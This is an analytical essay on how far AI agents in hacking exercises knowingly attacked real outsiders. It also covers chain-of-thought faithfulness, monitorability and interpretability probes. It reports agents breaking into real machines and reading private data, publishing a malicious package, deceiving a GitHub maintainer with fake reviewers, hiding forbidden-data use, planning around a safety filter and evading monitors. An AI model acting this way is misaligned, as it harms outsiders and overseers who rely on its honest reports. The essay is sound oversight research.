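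The agent could have known that the company was real and still believed that it had agreed to the attack, because many companies pay outsiders to test their security. To find out what the agent believed, Anthropic cut the transcript off at various points during the attack, inserted a question from a human and let the model answer. When asked whether this was a real operating company, it said yes 89 per cent of the time. When asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it said yes 75 per cent of the time and was otherwise unsure. When asked how likely three explanations were, it gave an average of 47 per cent to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27 per cent to a system built for the exercise and 25 per cent to a real company with no connection to it.

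Opus 4.7's main mistake was therefore about permission. An honest belief that the company had agreed would rule out a knowing violation, even if the belief was unreasonable. The agent's grounds for this belief were weak, since it relied on the company's name and on being able to reach the website from the exercise. It also found accounts on the system with addresses such as "ctf@example.com" (CTF stands for "capture the flag"). These may have looked like proof that the company was hosting a competition, but Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them during earlier break-ins.

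The 25 per cent is harder to excuse. An agent that sees a one in four chance that a company has nothing to do with the exercise, and still reads the data of that company's users, is taking a serious risk that it has no permission, which would be reckless. But the question listed an unrelated company as one of the options, so the agent may not have considered that possibility until it read the question.

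The same problem affects the model's apparent confessions. Whenever it said that it was authorised, Anthropic asked who had authorised it and whether that covered a real company's working system, and every time the model conceded that it had no permission. A lawyer would object that the question was leading. The answers are good evidence of negligence, because they show that the model could have worked out from what it had already read that it lacked permission, but they don't show that it had done so before it entered the system.

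Even a real arrangement with the company would not have made everything the agent did permissible, because the people whose chats it collected had claims of their own. The agent's belief in the arrangement could explain why it entered, but hardly explains why it thought it could delete somebody's account.

In its July account, Anthropic is inconsistent about why the four runs continued. It first says that in two of them the agent rationalised that the real company must be part of the exercise. Later it says that every agent that recognised a system as real and kept going assumed the system was part of the challenge. If only two runs contain that reasoning, Anthropic must have inferred it for the other two. Those agents may have made the same assumption without writing it down. They may instead have recognised that the system belonged to a stranger and continued without thinking about permission,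 or even knowing they had none.

Anthropic's September assessment describes the four runs as largely similar and says that all of them mistook the company for the fictional target, but its detailed results come only from the most aggressive run. The two unexplained runs could still include a knowing violation, and only their transcripts could show whether they do.

### Arguing back into the simulation

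The run that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public software repository, hoping the fictional company would install it. While trying to register, the agent noticed that PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups seemed "like the REAL internet". It wrote that publishing the package there would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution".

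The agent then convinced itself that its targets were not real. The websites it visited had genuine security certificates, but it did not recognise their issuers. The date on the machines was also in 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had staged the environment. A model's training data ends before people start using it, so it can mistake the correct date for one in the future.

The agent had already correctly concluded that its plan would be wrong if the library were real. Whether it went ahead depended only on whether it thought the library was real, and deciding that it was would have forced the agent to abandon its plan.

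More than 1,300 steps later, after trying to obtain a phone number and the money to pay for one, the agent found an email service that the library accepted, then published the package. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company and exposed its credentials, which the agent used to enter the company's database. The agent thought the systems that had installed the package were scripted actors in the exercise. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised long before this that the library was real.

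#### How biased the reasoning was

Anthropic measured the bias by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the agent had received from its tools, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results came from real systems. In the original run, the agent clearly described only three results, about 1 per cent, as real. It treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27 per cent were real.

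Some of that gap is reasonable, because the agent had read the prompt and the copies had not. Suppose an agent starts out thinking there is a 1 per cent chance it is on the real internet, because its operator has said otherwise. It then meets a series of independent signs, each ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Each sign multiplies the odds by ten, from 1:99 to 10:99, 100:99 and then 1,000:99, so the probability that it is on the real internet rises to about 9 per cent after one sign, 50 per cent after two and 91 per cent after three. The agent should therefore still believe the prompt after one sign, but not after three.

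Mythos 5 met far more than three signs that its targets were real, but what it wrote hardly changed. It treated each realistic detail as evidence of how elaborate the simulation was. If an agent expects a simulation to look exactly like the real internet, every sign is equally likely in both, so no sign can change the odds. Mythos 5 also overlooked a simpler explanation, that somebody might have made a mistake in setting up a test. This happens much more often than somebody building a copy of the internet with working shops, email services and security companies.

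Training may have led the model to overestimate the chance that it was in a simulation. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts because the websites or applications involved were fake, which they were. In one of these episodes, it needed to buy a ticket and had access only to a colleague's payment card. It noted that using somebody else's card without clear authorisation could be financial misuse, then decided to go ahead because it was in a sandbox anyway. The model had noticed that it lacked the colleague's permission and dismissed the point for the same reason it later gave in the real library.

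#### Which grade of fault fits

Anthropic also stopped the transcript at many points and asked whether the agent's actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might changed considerably over the run. The surrounding program twice replaced older text with a summary to make room for more, and the answers also changed after the second summary.

| Point in the run | Answers that acknowledged possible real effects | Grade of fault this suggests |
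|---|---|---|
| Shortly after the agent decided to publish the package | Up to about 88 per cent | Recklessness |
| While it was still looking for a way to register | Mostly 5 to 25 per cent | Recklessness at some moments, mistake of fact at others |
| When it published the package | Almost none | Mistake of fact |
| After the second summary, as it prepared another package | About 40 per cent, then about 30 | Recklessness at some moments, mistake of fact at others |

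These figures show how often answers mentioned a possible effect, not how probable the agent thought that effect was. When Anthropic asked for a probability shortly after the decision, one copy put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, the copy called that number "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2 per cent or less. The *Model Penal Code* does not set a minimum for a "substantial" risk, but a 5 per cent chance of planting malicious software on strangers' machines seems substantial when the only benefit is a better result in an exercise.

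Wilful blindness is an imperfect fit. Under the test in *Global-Tech*, the agent would have had to believe that the internet was very probably real and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Pentalpha, in that case, took such a step by keeping the truth from its own lawyer. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, which Anthropic calls negligent, but it did not avoid the evidence, since it read it and explained it away.

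Explaining evidence away is arguably a more effective way to avoid knowledge, but it is hard to show that it was deliberate, because a person who does this on purpose must already know what he is trying not to believe. Anthropic found no sign that the agent was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning.

The *Code*'s high-probability rule exempts anyone who actually believes the opposite, which has the awkward result that someone who deceives himself completely has a better defence than someone who only half succeeds. One remedy is to judge the agent by its state of mind when it decided to act. A driver who is too drunk to see a pedestrian is still to blame, because he was sober when he decided to drink. Mythos 5 may have sincerely believed in the simulation when it published the package, but it had decided to publish while it was still willing to admit that real people might suffer.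 The agent is therefore best described as reckless at the time of the decision, though it also came close to knowledge in one passage of the original transcript, where it recognised that the internet was real and then argued itself out of that conclusion one step later.

### A model that tested its surroundings

The sixth run involved an internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5. The agent's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the agent went onto the internet while looking for it. Unlike Mythos 5, it tested whether the internet was real, and it reasoned about the tests for roughly 50,000 words or word fragments. The results seemed mixed. For example, a certificate exactly matched the genuine one, but one reply came back too quickly to have travelled over a real network. The agent concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet.

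The agent then scanned the addresses near its old target, assumed that the machines there were targets for other competitors, and broke into one. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

This agent has the best claim to a mistake of fact for the period before it recognised the company, because it had at least tried to find out whether its targets were real. English law now takes such steps into account in judging whether a belief in consent was reasonable. The agent's conclusion that the targets were not real is harder to defend. Separate copies of the model that saw each piece of evidence on its own judged 66 per cent of it to be a sign of the real internet, while the agent itself had judged 31 per cent of it that way. When Anthropic suggested to the model that its reasoning had been biased, it always accepted at least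 part of the criticism, and in 28 per cent of its answers it concluded that the internet was real.

Once the agent recognised the company, carrying on would probably have been a knowing violation. Its decision to stop suggests that its belief about who owned the machine affected what it did, as the fifth element requires. But it gave the limits of its task as the reason, and whether a company is within those limits doesn't determine whether it has consented. In July, Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better, since only the newest of the three had stopped. When Anthropic later reran that model from the same point, it rarely stopped, which weakened the suggestion.

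### Eight attempts to quit

The fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September, happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally gave its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, so it could no longer reach the target or complete the exercise. It realised this and used a command meant to end the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had set up the surrounding program incorrectly. The agent tried to give up seven more times during the run.

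The agent looked for other ways to reach its target and found a machine belonging to an outside organisation. It took control of the machine using a password from a file stored there, then collected more credentials, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's private information. The run ended when the agent reached its limit on how much text it could write.

In its preliminary assessment, Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three, largely because the agent kept trying to stop. Although these attempts made no difference to the person whose information the agent read, they are good evidence that it wasn't pursuing some aim of its own, since an agent looking for an opportunity to attack outsiders would be unlikely to ask to leave.

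The attempts are weaker evidence of choice than they seem. The agent could recognise a reason to stop and act on it, but the reason was that its task had become impossible. Fischer and Ravizza's test concerns reasons against the act itself, including some moral ones. Similarly, a student who wants to leave an exam because the paper is missing a page has not shown that he would refuse to search another student's bag.

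The broken command didn't force the agent to enter anyone's machine either. Unlike the defendant in *Smith v Stone*, whom other people carried in, the agent entered by its own action. The surrounding program kept prompting it for a next step, but the agent chose each step. It could have repeated the command or done something harmless until its allowance ran out. The defendant in *Gilbert v Stone*, who entered because armed men threatened him, had a better excuse and was still liable. Anthropic shares the blame, though, because it gave the agent a way out that did not work.

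The agent's writing suggests that it was usually mistaken about who owned the machines. It never described its surroundings as a simulation, but in 87 per cent of its passages of reasoning it treated its targets as part of the exercise. It did not ask in any passage whether it was authorised. When questioned later, it always said that it was, and it never considered an unrelated outsider the most likely owner.

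Three passages from the same part of the run are more troubling. In one, the agent wrote that the machines it had found were probably not part of its challenge and might be random machines that somebody was renting. A few steps later, it wondered whether one of them was another unrelated server, and whether it could log in. If it entered a machine while it still thought this, the entry might count as knowing under the *Model Penal Code*, because "probably" could amount to a high probability. Anthropic doesn't say whether the agent had doubted the machine it entered. Later the agent again treated the machines around it as part of the exercise, so what it believed when it entered is uncertain.

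### The maintainer who refused

In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the operator had wrongly told the agent that it had no internet access. In a fifth case, the operator had provided internet access on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests what advanced models can do. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on simulated company networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

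AISI had given the agents a hacking challenge, with internet access mainly for downloading tools. It had not specifically told them to keep their activity off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within its scope. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents with all the instructions they needed acted the same way.

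In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for words related to its challenge and found a developer's project that had nothing to do with the test. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* explains that activity around this project led the agent to a second developer, whose public email address contained a term that also appeared in the test network's records. The agent concluded from these coincidences that both developers were part of the exercise.

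The agent then hid malicious code in what looked like an ordinary repair and asked the project to accept it. It created a second account, used it to pose as an independent reviewer and recommend the change, and emailed both developers under invented names. When another user warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it then replaced the malicious part with a new version while claiming to have corrected an accidental mistake. The maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, rejected the code.

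#### What the agent believed about the developers

The agent considered whether its surroundings were real. In a passage that iTnews quotes from AISI's technical report, it wrote, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." In Anthropic's test, the same model had taken the year 2026 as proof that it was in a simulation. The date was the same in both tests, so something else must explain the different conclusions. It may have been that AISI's agent had working internet access and no prompt saying it didn't.

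A real website can host fictional people. The organisers of an exercise could open GitHub accounts and pose as developers, and iTnews reports that the agent seems to have concluded that something like this was happening. If so, its mistake was like that of Opus 4.7, which accepted that a company was real but assumed that the company was taking part in the exercise. AISI calls the evidence mixed and can't say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed that it was in a fictional scenario.

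The agent's carefully planned use of false identities does not settle whether it believed its targets were real. According to a diagram of its reasoning in AISI's report, the agent decided to wait a few minutes before posting the fake reviewer's comment so that the comment would look independent (reproduced in Willison (2026), which links to the full report). The agent therefore understood very well what a maintainer would object to. But a hacking exercise can include characters whom the participant is supposed to trick, and an agent would plan just as carefully to deceive them. The deception is strong evidence that the agent expected a refusal, but much weaker evidence that it thought a real person would be refusing.

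The final version of the malicious code relied on an address that existed only inside the test network, so it would not have worked on the developers' own machines. This suggests that the agent believed the developers were part of the exercise, since it would then have expected their machines to reach that address. The agent may instead have been trying to avoid harming real people, but then it would have had little reason to work so hard to get the code accepted. AISI found that earlier versions could have harmed real users.

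If the maintainer had agreed, his agreement would probably have been worthless, because the agent had lied about what the code did and who had checked it. He refused, so the attack on the project failed. The agent did briefly gain access to one outsider's computing environment, when a suspicious user ran the code in an isolated setting to see what it did. That user chose to run the code, but this was hardly consent to the agent's access.

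The case for a knowing violation is stronger for GitHub itself. The agent thought the site was probably real, opened several false accounts and used an anonymising network to get past the checks on new users. GitHub has confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke the site's terms. An agent that disguises itself to pass a real company's checks has good reason to think the company would turn it away if it knew the truth. AISI's permission to use the internet could not change that, since AISI does not own GitHub. It still matters whether the agent had decided GitHub was real before it opened the accounts.

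### Whether these were operational failures

In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the program and test environment around the model. On this reading, Anthropic and Irregular had connected the machines wrongly and misinformed the models, which then did as they were told. Anthropic said it was arguably reasonable for the models to believe, as a result, that they were in a simulation.

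Anthropic had an interest in this reading, because customers can be confident in a model if the only fault lay in a test network, and Anthropic shared responsibility for that network with a supplier. It also compared itself favourably with OpenAI, whose models had broken out of isolation by exploiting an unknown weakness. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular, the other party with direct knowledge of the set-up, said its investigation was continuing, praised Anthropic's collaboration and transparency, and looked forward to working together again.

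Since September, Anthropic has attributed the models' behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, meaning a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* notes that this contradicts the July explanation. The new account deserves more trust partly because it is less convenient for Anthropic. Anthropic admits that it trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one that had not practised on tasks where the right response was to accept failure. Employees had found that version more usable, and Anthropic now considers the choice a mistake.

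The September account also serves Anthropic's interests. It presents the company's newer models as better behaved and supports its public argument for slowing the development of advanced AI. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give a model's explanation of its reasoning.

Some outside observers still put most of the blame on the tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the four incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. Willison found the AISI case "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous requests and had not restricted network access. The security expert Bruce Schneier puts more emphasis on the agents. His *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity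 Challenges* (2026) calls what they did "genie behavior", which suggests granting a wish by means the wisher never wanted.

These readings mostly answer different questions. Faulty connections explain how the agents reached strangers' machines, and better isolation would probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. But the faulty connections don't explain how the agents responded to the evidence they found on those machines. All four of Anthropic's models were given the same false statement about the internet, yet one tested it, one tried to quit, one accepted that its target was real and one found reasons to dismiss the evidence. The exercises also differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the set-up alone can't account for such different reasoning.

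A faulty test can also cause an agent's mistake without excusing everything the agent does afterward. If the publisher had wrongly told its agent that every machine on the network belonged to the publisher, that error would explain why the agent first connected to the printing firm's server, but not why it read the firm's letter of refusal and concluded that somebody had forged it to make the exercise more realistic.

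AISI's case is the hardest to describe as a purely operational failure, because AISI had deliberately provided internet access and the agent had worked out that GitHub was probably real. Anthropic left the case out of its September assessment but said it planned to examine those transcripts too. AISI said it intended to arrange an independent review by METR.

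## Whether stated reasoning reveals what drove the action

Much of the case that an agent knew what it was doing depends on something it wrote before it acted. Suppose the publisher's agent writes, "This machine is out of scope," and then logs in to the printing firm's server. The sentence could report a state that guided the agent's next steps, for example by leading it to pick a login that would attract less attention. It could also be true but have no effect on the action, if the model registered the limit but chose the login without using that information. Or the model may have written the sentence because stories about break-ins contain similar remarks.

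The fifth element of a knowing violation requires a state that guided the agent. If the sentence is merely typical text, even the agent's awareness is in doubt. The words also concern the operator's limits rather than the owner's consent, as do the remarks about scope in the Hugging Face transcripts.

A sentence can also gain influence after the model has written it, because the model reads its own reasoning before each new step. An agent may write a remark as a cliché and then stop because of it two lines later. Researchers can measure this influence by editing the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after a cut, the model did not need the missing part to reach it.

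### Testing faithfulness with hints

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps match the reasoning the model actually used. That reasoning is hard to observe, so researchers usually look for behaviour that the written steps can't explain. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped, giving a plausible argument each time. Something other than the rivers' lengths must have contributed to at least one answer, and neither argument mentions it. Models trained to reason at length before answering do better on such tests but are not entirely faithful.

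In the best-known test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought includes the hint as a reason for the answer.

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran this test on two models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. One kind of hint stated that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system, then gave the answer. Claude's reasoning disclosed the use of this information 41 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 19 per cent. The models had not actually broken into a system, but their reasoning usually left out a fact about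 permission that had affected their answers.

Calculating such a percentage requires correcting for chance. Suppose a hint appears in 1,000 four-option questions, and 200 answers move to the hinted option while 40 move to the two remaining options, 20 to each. The hint can't have caused those 40 moves, so about 20 of the 200 probably happened by chance as well. The hint therefore caused about 180 changes. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 45 of them, the rate is 45/180, or 25 per cent.

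*Lie to Me* reports a figure of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, much higher than Chen and colleagues' 39 per cent. It also describes earlier work which found that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning. An investigator therefore can't apply a published percentage to an agent that has spent thirty hours in a hacking exercise.

Agents may write down more than these models did. A model can follow a hint without writing anything about it, but an agent working through hundreds of steps has to keep track of its plan, mainly in its text. It needs to record which login worked and which machine it has already searched. But it can carry out the plan without recording that the owner would object, so the facts about permission that an investigator most wants may be among the easiest for an agent to leave out.

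### Why silence is weaker evidence than an admission

Suppose that, before reading the transcript, an investigator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the publisher's agent was aware that permission was missing. Suppose also that an aware agent would write an admission 25 per cent of the time, and an unaware one would write the same words 1 per cent of the time. If the transcript contains an admission, the probability that the agent was aware rises to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.01), or about 96 per cent. If it contains none, the probability falls only to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.99), or about 43 per cent.

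Silence would be stronger evidence that an agent was unaware if aware agents usually admitted their awareness. If they did so 75 per cent of the time, close to the figure in *Lie to Me*, silence would reduce the probability of awareness to about 20 per cent. An admission would be weaker evidence of awareness if unaware agents often wrote the same words out of habit. If they did so 10 per cent of the time and aware agents 25 per cent, an admission would raise the probability only to about 71 per cent. These rates are illustrations, since nobody has measured them for real intrusions.

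An agent that leaves something out is not necessarily hiding it. Keeping a secret through a long run is hard for current models. Anthropic gave several models a password, told them never to reveal it, even in their reasoning, and had another agent try to extract it over many exchanges. No model was particularly good at keeping the password secret in long conversations. Ordinary omission doesn't require this ability, because a model can fail to mention something nobody has asked about.

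Omissions from a model's stated reasoning have probably become harder to interpret since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had read most of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's reasoning can detect what the model is doing. It differs from faithfulness because, as *Lie to Me* explains, a model can appear faithful and still omit key factors. According to OpenAI, Astra can control its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths".

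When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes committed sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text. The company stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

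A model that does fewer incriminating things would be expected to produce less incriminating reasoning, so the two findings are compatible. But if the monitor that raised the flags relied partly on the reasoning, some of the fall could come from the reasoning having become less informative. A related limit applies to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which measures how often the model thinks about how someone will grade or monitor it. According to a revision of 9 September, the measurement covers only thoughts that appear in the chain of thought, and an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

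Future transcripts may contain less reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass intermediate results through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more computation before it writes a word. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were alarmed mainly by the precedent, and not necessarily by the design's effect on Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

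### Looking for the concept inside the model

A language model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, which its layers revise one after another to predict the next piece. A developer can record these activations, so an investigator doesn't have to rely on what the model wrote.

The simplest tool is a probe. To build one for the concept of being tested, Anthropic collected prompts that described a situation as a test and matching prompts that described it without that framing. It then averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

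v = mean(h | test) − mean(h | no test),

where h is the list of activations. The result, v, is a direction that points from "no test" towards "test". For any new text, the product h · v measures how far the activations lie in that direction, and a high score suggests that the model has registered the text as a test. One could build a probe for "unauthorised" in the same way.

Anthropic used two further tools in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report it published with the model in April 2026. A sparse autoencoder separates the activations into many "features", which researchers interpret by looking at the texts that activate each one most. An activation verbaliser is a version of the model that Anthropic trained to describe activations in ordinary sentences. It sometimes invents details, so Anthropic trusts it mainly when the same concept recurs.

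#### Mythos Preview's unauthorised actions

In one case, Anthropic had told an early version of Mythos Preview not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted that number and widened the margin of error around it so that the estimate would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

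No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for possessing privileged information became strongly active. When the model set the margin of error, features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active too. The activations help show when the model became aware of what it was doing, and they are evidence that the search was innocent but the cover-up was deliberate. The model's stated reasoning already revealed much of the cover-up, so the two kinds of evidence support each other.

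In another case, a safety filter blocked a setting that would have removed restrictions. The model wrote that the filter was right, then planned a way round it. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active while it wrote this plan, although the text mentioned none of them. But the verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting round a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

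In a third case, a user asked the model to submit a signed piece of work. The model said it lacked the credentials to sign it, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the machine for credentials it had not been given. A feature for security risks became more active as the search went on. Anthropic found evidence that the model registered the search as possibly unsafe or as crossing a boundary, but no clear evidence that the model knew it was wrong. The user's remark may have looked like encouragement.

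Anthropic's summary goes further than the last two cases, stating that the model "often recognizes transgressive actions as such while taking them". In June, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5, the model that later convinced itself that a real software library was part of a simulation. A general finding that a model recognises its transgressions can't show what it registered in a particular run, especially one in which it had decided that no one real was involved.

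All three cases involved limits set by the operator or the user. A feature for policy violation may be active whenever a model breaks a rule, whether or not the rule protects an outsider. To find out whether the publisher's agent registered the printing firm's refusal, researchers would need a probe that distinguishes an owner's refusal from an operator's prohibition. They could build it from four groups of prompts: both the owner and the operator allow the entry, both forbid it, only the owner forbids it, or only the operator forbids it.

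#### Information that is present and information that a model can use

A probe that detects "unauthorised" shows only that the information was present in the activations. A probe can recover facts that have no effect on what the model does next, just as a company's archive may contain a letter that nobody on the board has read.

The concept may also apply to someone in the text rather than to the model. When Anthropic searched training records for worrying features, it had to discard groups of records in which the model was only reading about a subject such as deception, or writing a story in which a character mentioned it. Its emotion probes respond to the emotions of any character, including the user. If the publisher's agent reads a news report about an unauthorised intruder, the probe may respond to the intruder in the report.

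In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues try to identify the information that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations there would change the activations in the final layer, now or later in the text, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(layer).

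The Jacobian lens applies J to the activations at one point, then uses the model's usual conversion from final activations to words to produce a ranked list of words the model is disposed to write. The averaging separates concepts the model could talk about in many contexts from words that merely happen to come next in one text.

The lens shows only a small part of the model's processing. When a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read appeared in the lens at any one point. Other information affects the output without appearing in the lens. For example, a model can use the number of characters in a line to place a line break without that number ever becoming available for it to report.

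This gives the difference between belief and awareness a functional meaning. The sleeping woman's belief about the house next door is stored but not in use. If the lens shows "unauthorised" as an agent writes the command to enter, the concept is at least available for reasoning and report at that moment. That is better evidence of awareness than a probe's detection of the same concept elsewhere in the activations.

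Gurnee and colleagues describe a test close to the subject of consent, in which Claude Opus 4.6 had a subordinate agent approve an action Claude wanted to take, then used the approval as if a human had given it. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared in the lens output as Claude wrote the message, and "unsafe" appeared as it acted. The model seems to have registered that the approval was not genuine, though the missing permission was again the operator's.

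The absence of such words would be harder to interpret. The lens can detect only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so it would miss "without the owner's permission" as a whole. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that well-practised behaviour may bypass this part of the processing. If training had made getting past barriers automatic, an agent might enter a stranger's server without the concept of permission showing up.

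### Changing what the model represents

An intervention goes further than a probe, because researchers change the representation and watch what happens to the behaviour. Having found a direction v, they can replace the activations h with

h′ = h + a · v,

while the model is running. A positive a strengthens the concept and a negative a suppresses it. If the behaviour changes, and changing the activations by a similar amount in a random direction has no such effect, then the concept probably helps to produce the behaviour.

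#### The sense of being tested

Gurnee and colleagues applied this method to a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a company's assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of runs its reasoning stated that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", the model mentioned a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

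The remark about a test therefore reflected a state that had helped to restrain the model in some runs, and was not just typical text. That state was not the only restraint, since the model still declined in 167 runs, often because it reasoned that blackmail was wrong whatever its situation.

Models can also register a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's responses in simulated conversations designed to reveal bad behaviour, excluding scenarios that mentioned testing. It found signs of test awareness in 7.6 per cent of the responses, and in most of these the model had written nothing about being tested. Another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. In one conversation, the model refused to help buy weapons-grade uranium and wrote only about the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the verbaliser's output described the exchange as a safety evaluation. The verbaliser detected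 signs of test awareness in only seven of about 2,700 responses from ordinary work inside Anthropic.

This matters for agents that may have mistaken a real company for part of an exercise. An agent may have mistaken its surroundings for a simulation even if its reasoning never mentions one, and its activations could then provide evidence of a mistake of fact that the transcript doesn't show. But the tools are not yet reliable enough to decide such a case alone. Anthropic's probe for test awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser.

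#### The sense of doing something unsafe

In the case of the model that searched for credentials, Anthropic also suppressed a feature for unsafe and risky code. The model then searched less, because searching no longer came up as an option and it used ordinary means instead. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, but because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other cases, a moderate increase made the bad behaviour more common, and only a larger increase led to refusals.

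Anthropic explains this by saying that the feature represents both the idea of the act and something like disapproval of it. At low strength the feature introduces the idea, but at high strength the disapproval dominates. If that is right, finding the feature active during an intrusion is ambiguous, because at that strength it may have made the entry more likely. The intervention does show that the representation was connected to the model's actions, which the fifth element of a knowing violation requires.

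Strengthening a feature provides weaker evidence that the model could have done otherwise because, like leaving out training data, it changes the process itself without giving the model a new reason. A drug might similarly make a burglar too anxious to climb through a window.

Interventions can also reveal causes that no chain of thought mentions. Anthropic cut off records of coding sessions just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and had the model continue from that point many times. Strengthening its representations of feeling peaceful or relaxed made destructive actions more common, while strengthening those of frustration or paranoia made them less common. A model is unlikely to cite relaxation as its reason for deleting files. But the same experiments suggest that reasoning does affect action, because the model was less likely to act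 destructively when it deliberated first.

For the publisher's agent and its sentence "This machine is out of scope", the three possibilities would lead to different results.

| Test | The sentence reports a state that guided the entry | The sentence is true but idle | The sentence is typical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe the activations just before the agent writes it | The limit registers | The limit registers | The limit need not register |
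| Suppress that representation and continue the run | The agent enters in a different way, or becomes more or less likely to enter | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |
| Look for the sentence in runs where the machine was within scope | It rarely appears | It rarely appears | It appears there too |

The results would rarely be that clear. Suppressing one direction may leave other traces of the same information intact, so the agent's awareness may have affected the entry even if the entry doesn't change. The intervention may also disturb something else, so a changed entry doesn't prove that the agent had weighed the limit.

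Even perfect results would leave open whether there is a subject who knows. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models they studied have experiences, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a commentary on their work, concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has them. Such results can count as evidence of awareness under functional accounts of knowledge, but not under accounts that require feeling.

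### Explanations and apologies after the fact

After an incident, people often ask the model why it acted as it did, and the model may give a clear explanation and a full apology. That explanation can't have influenced the act, whereas reasoning the model wrote beforehand could have.

A later explanation could still be accurate. If the same model reads the complete transcript, it recomputes much the same activations, so the relevant information may be available to it. Models sometimes report their own internal states. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, researchers inserted a concept into the activations, and the model reported it in about 54 per cent of trials. When they disabled a small set of components that pass such concepts along the text, the rate fell to 9 per cent. Such reports depend partly on real internal states, but the model missed the concept almost half the time.

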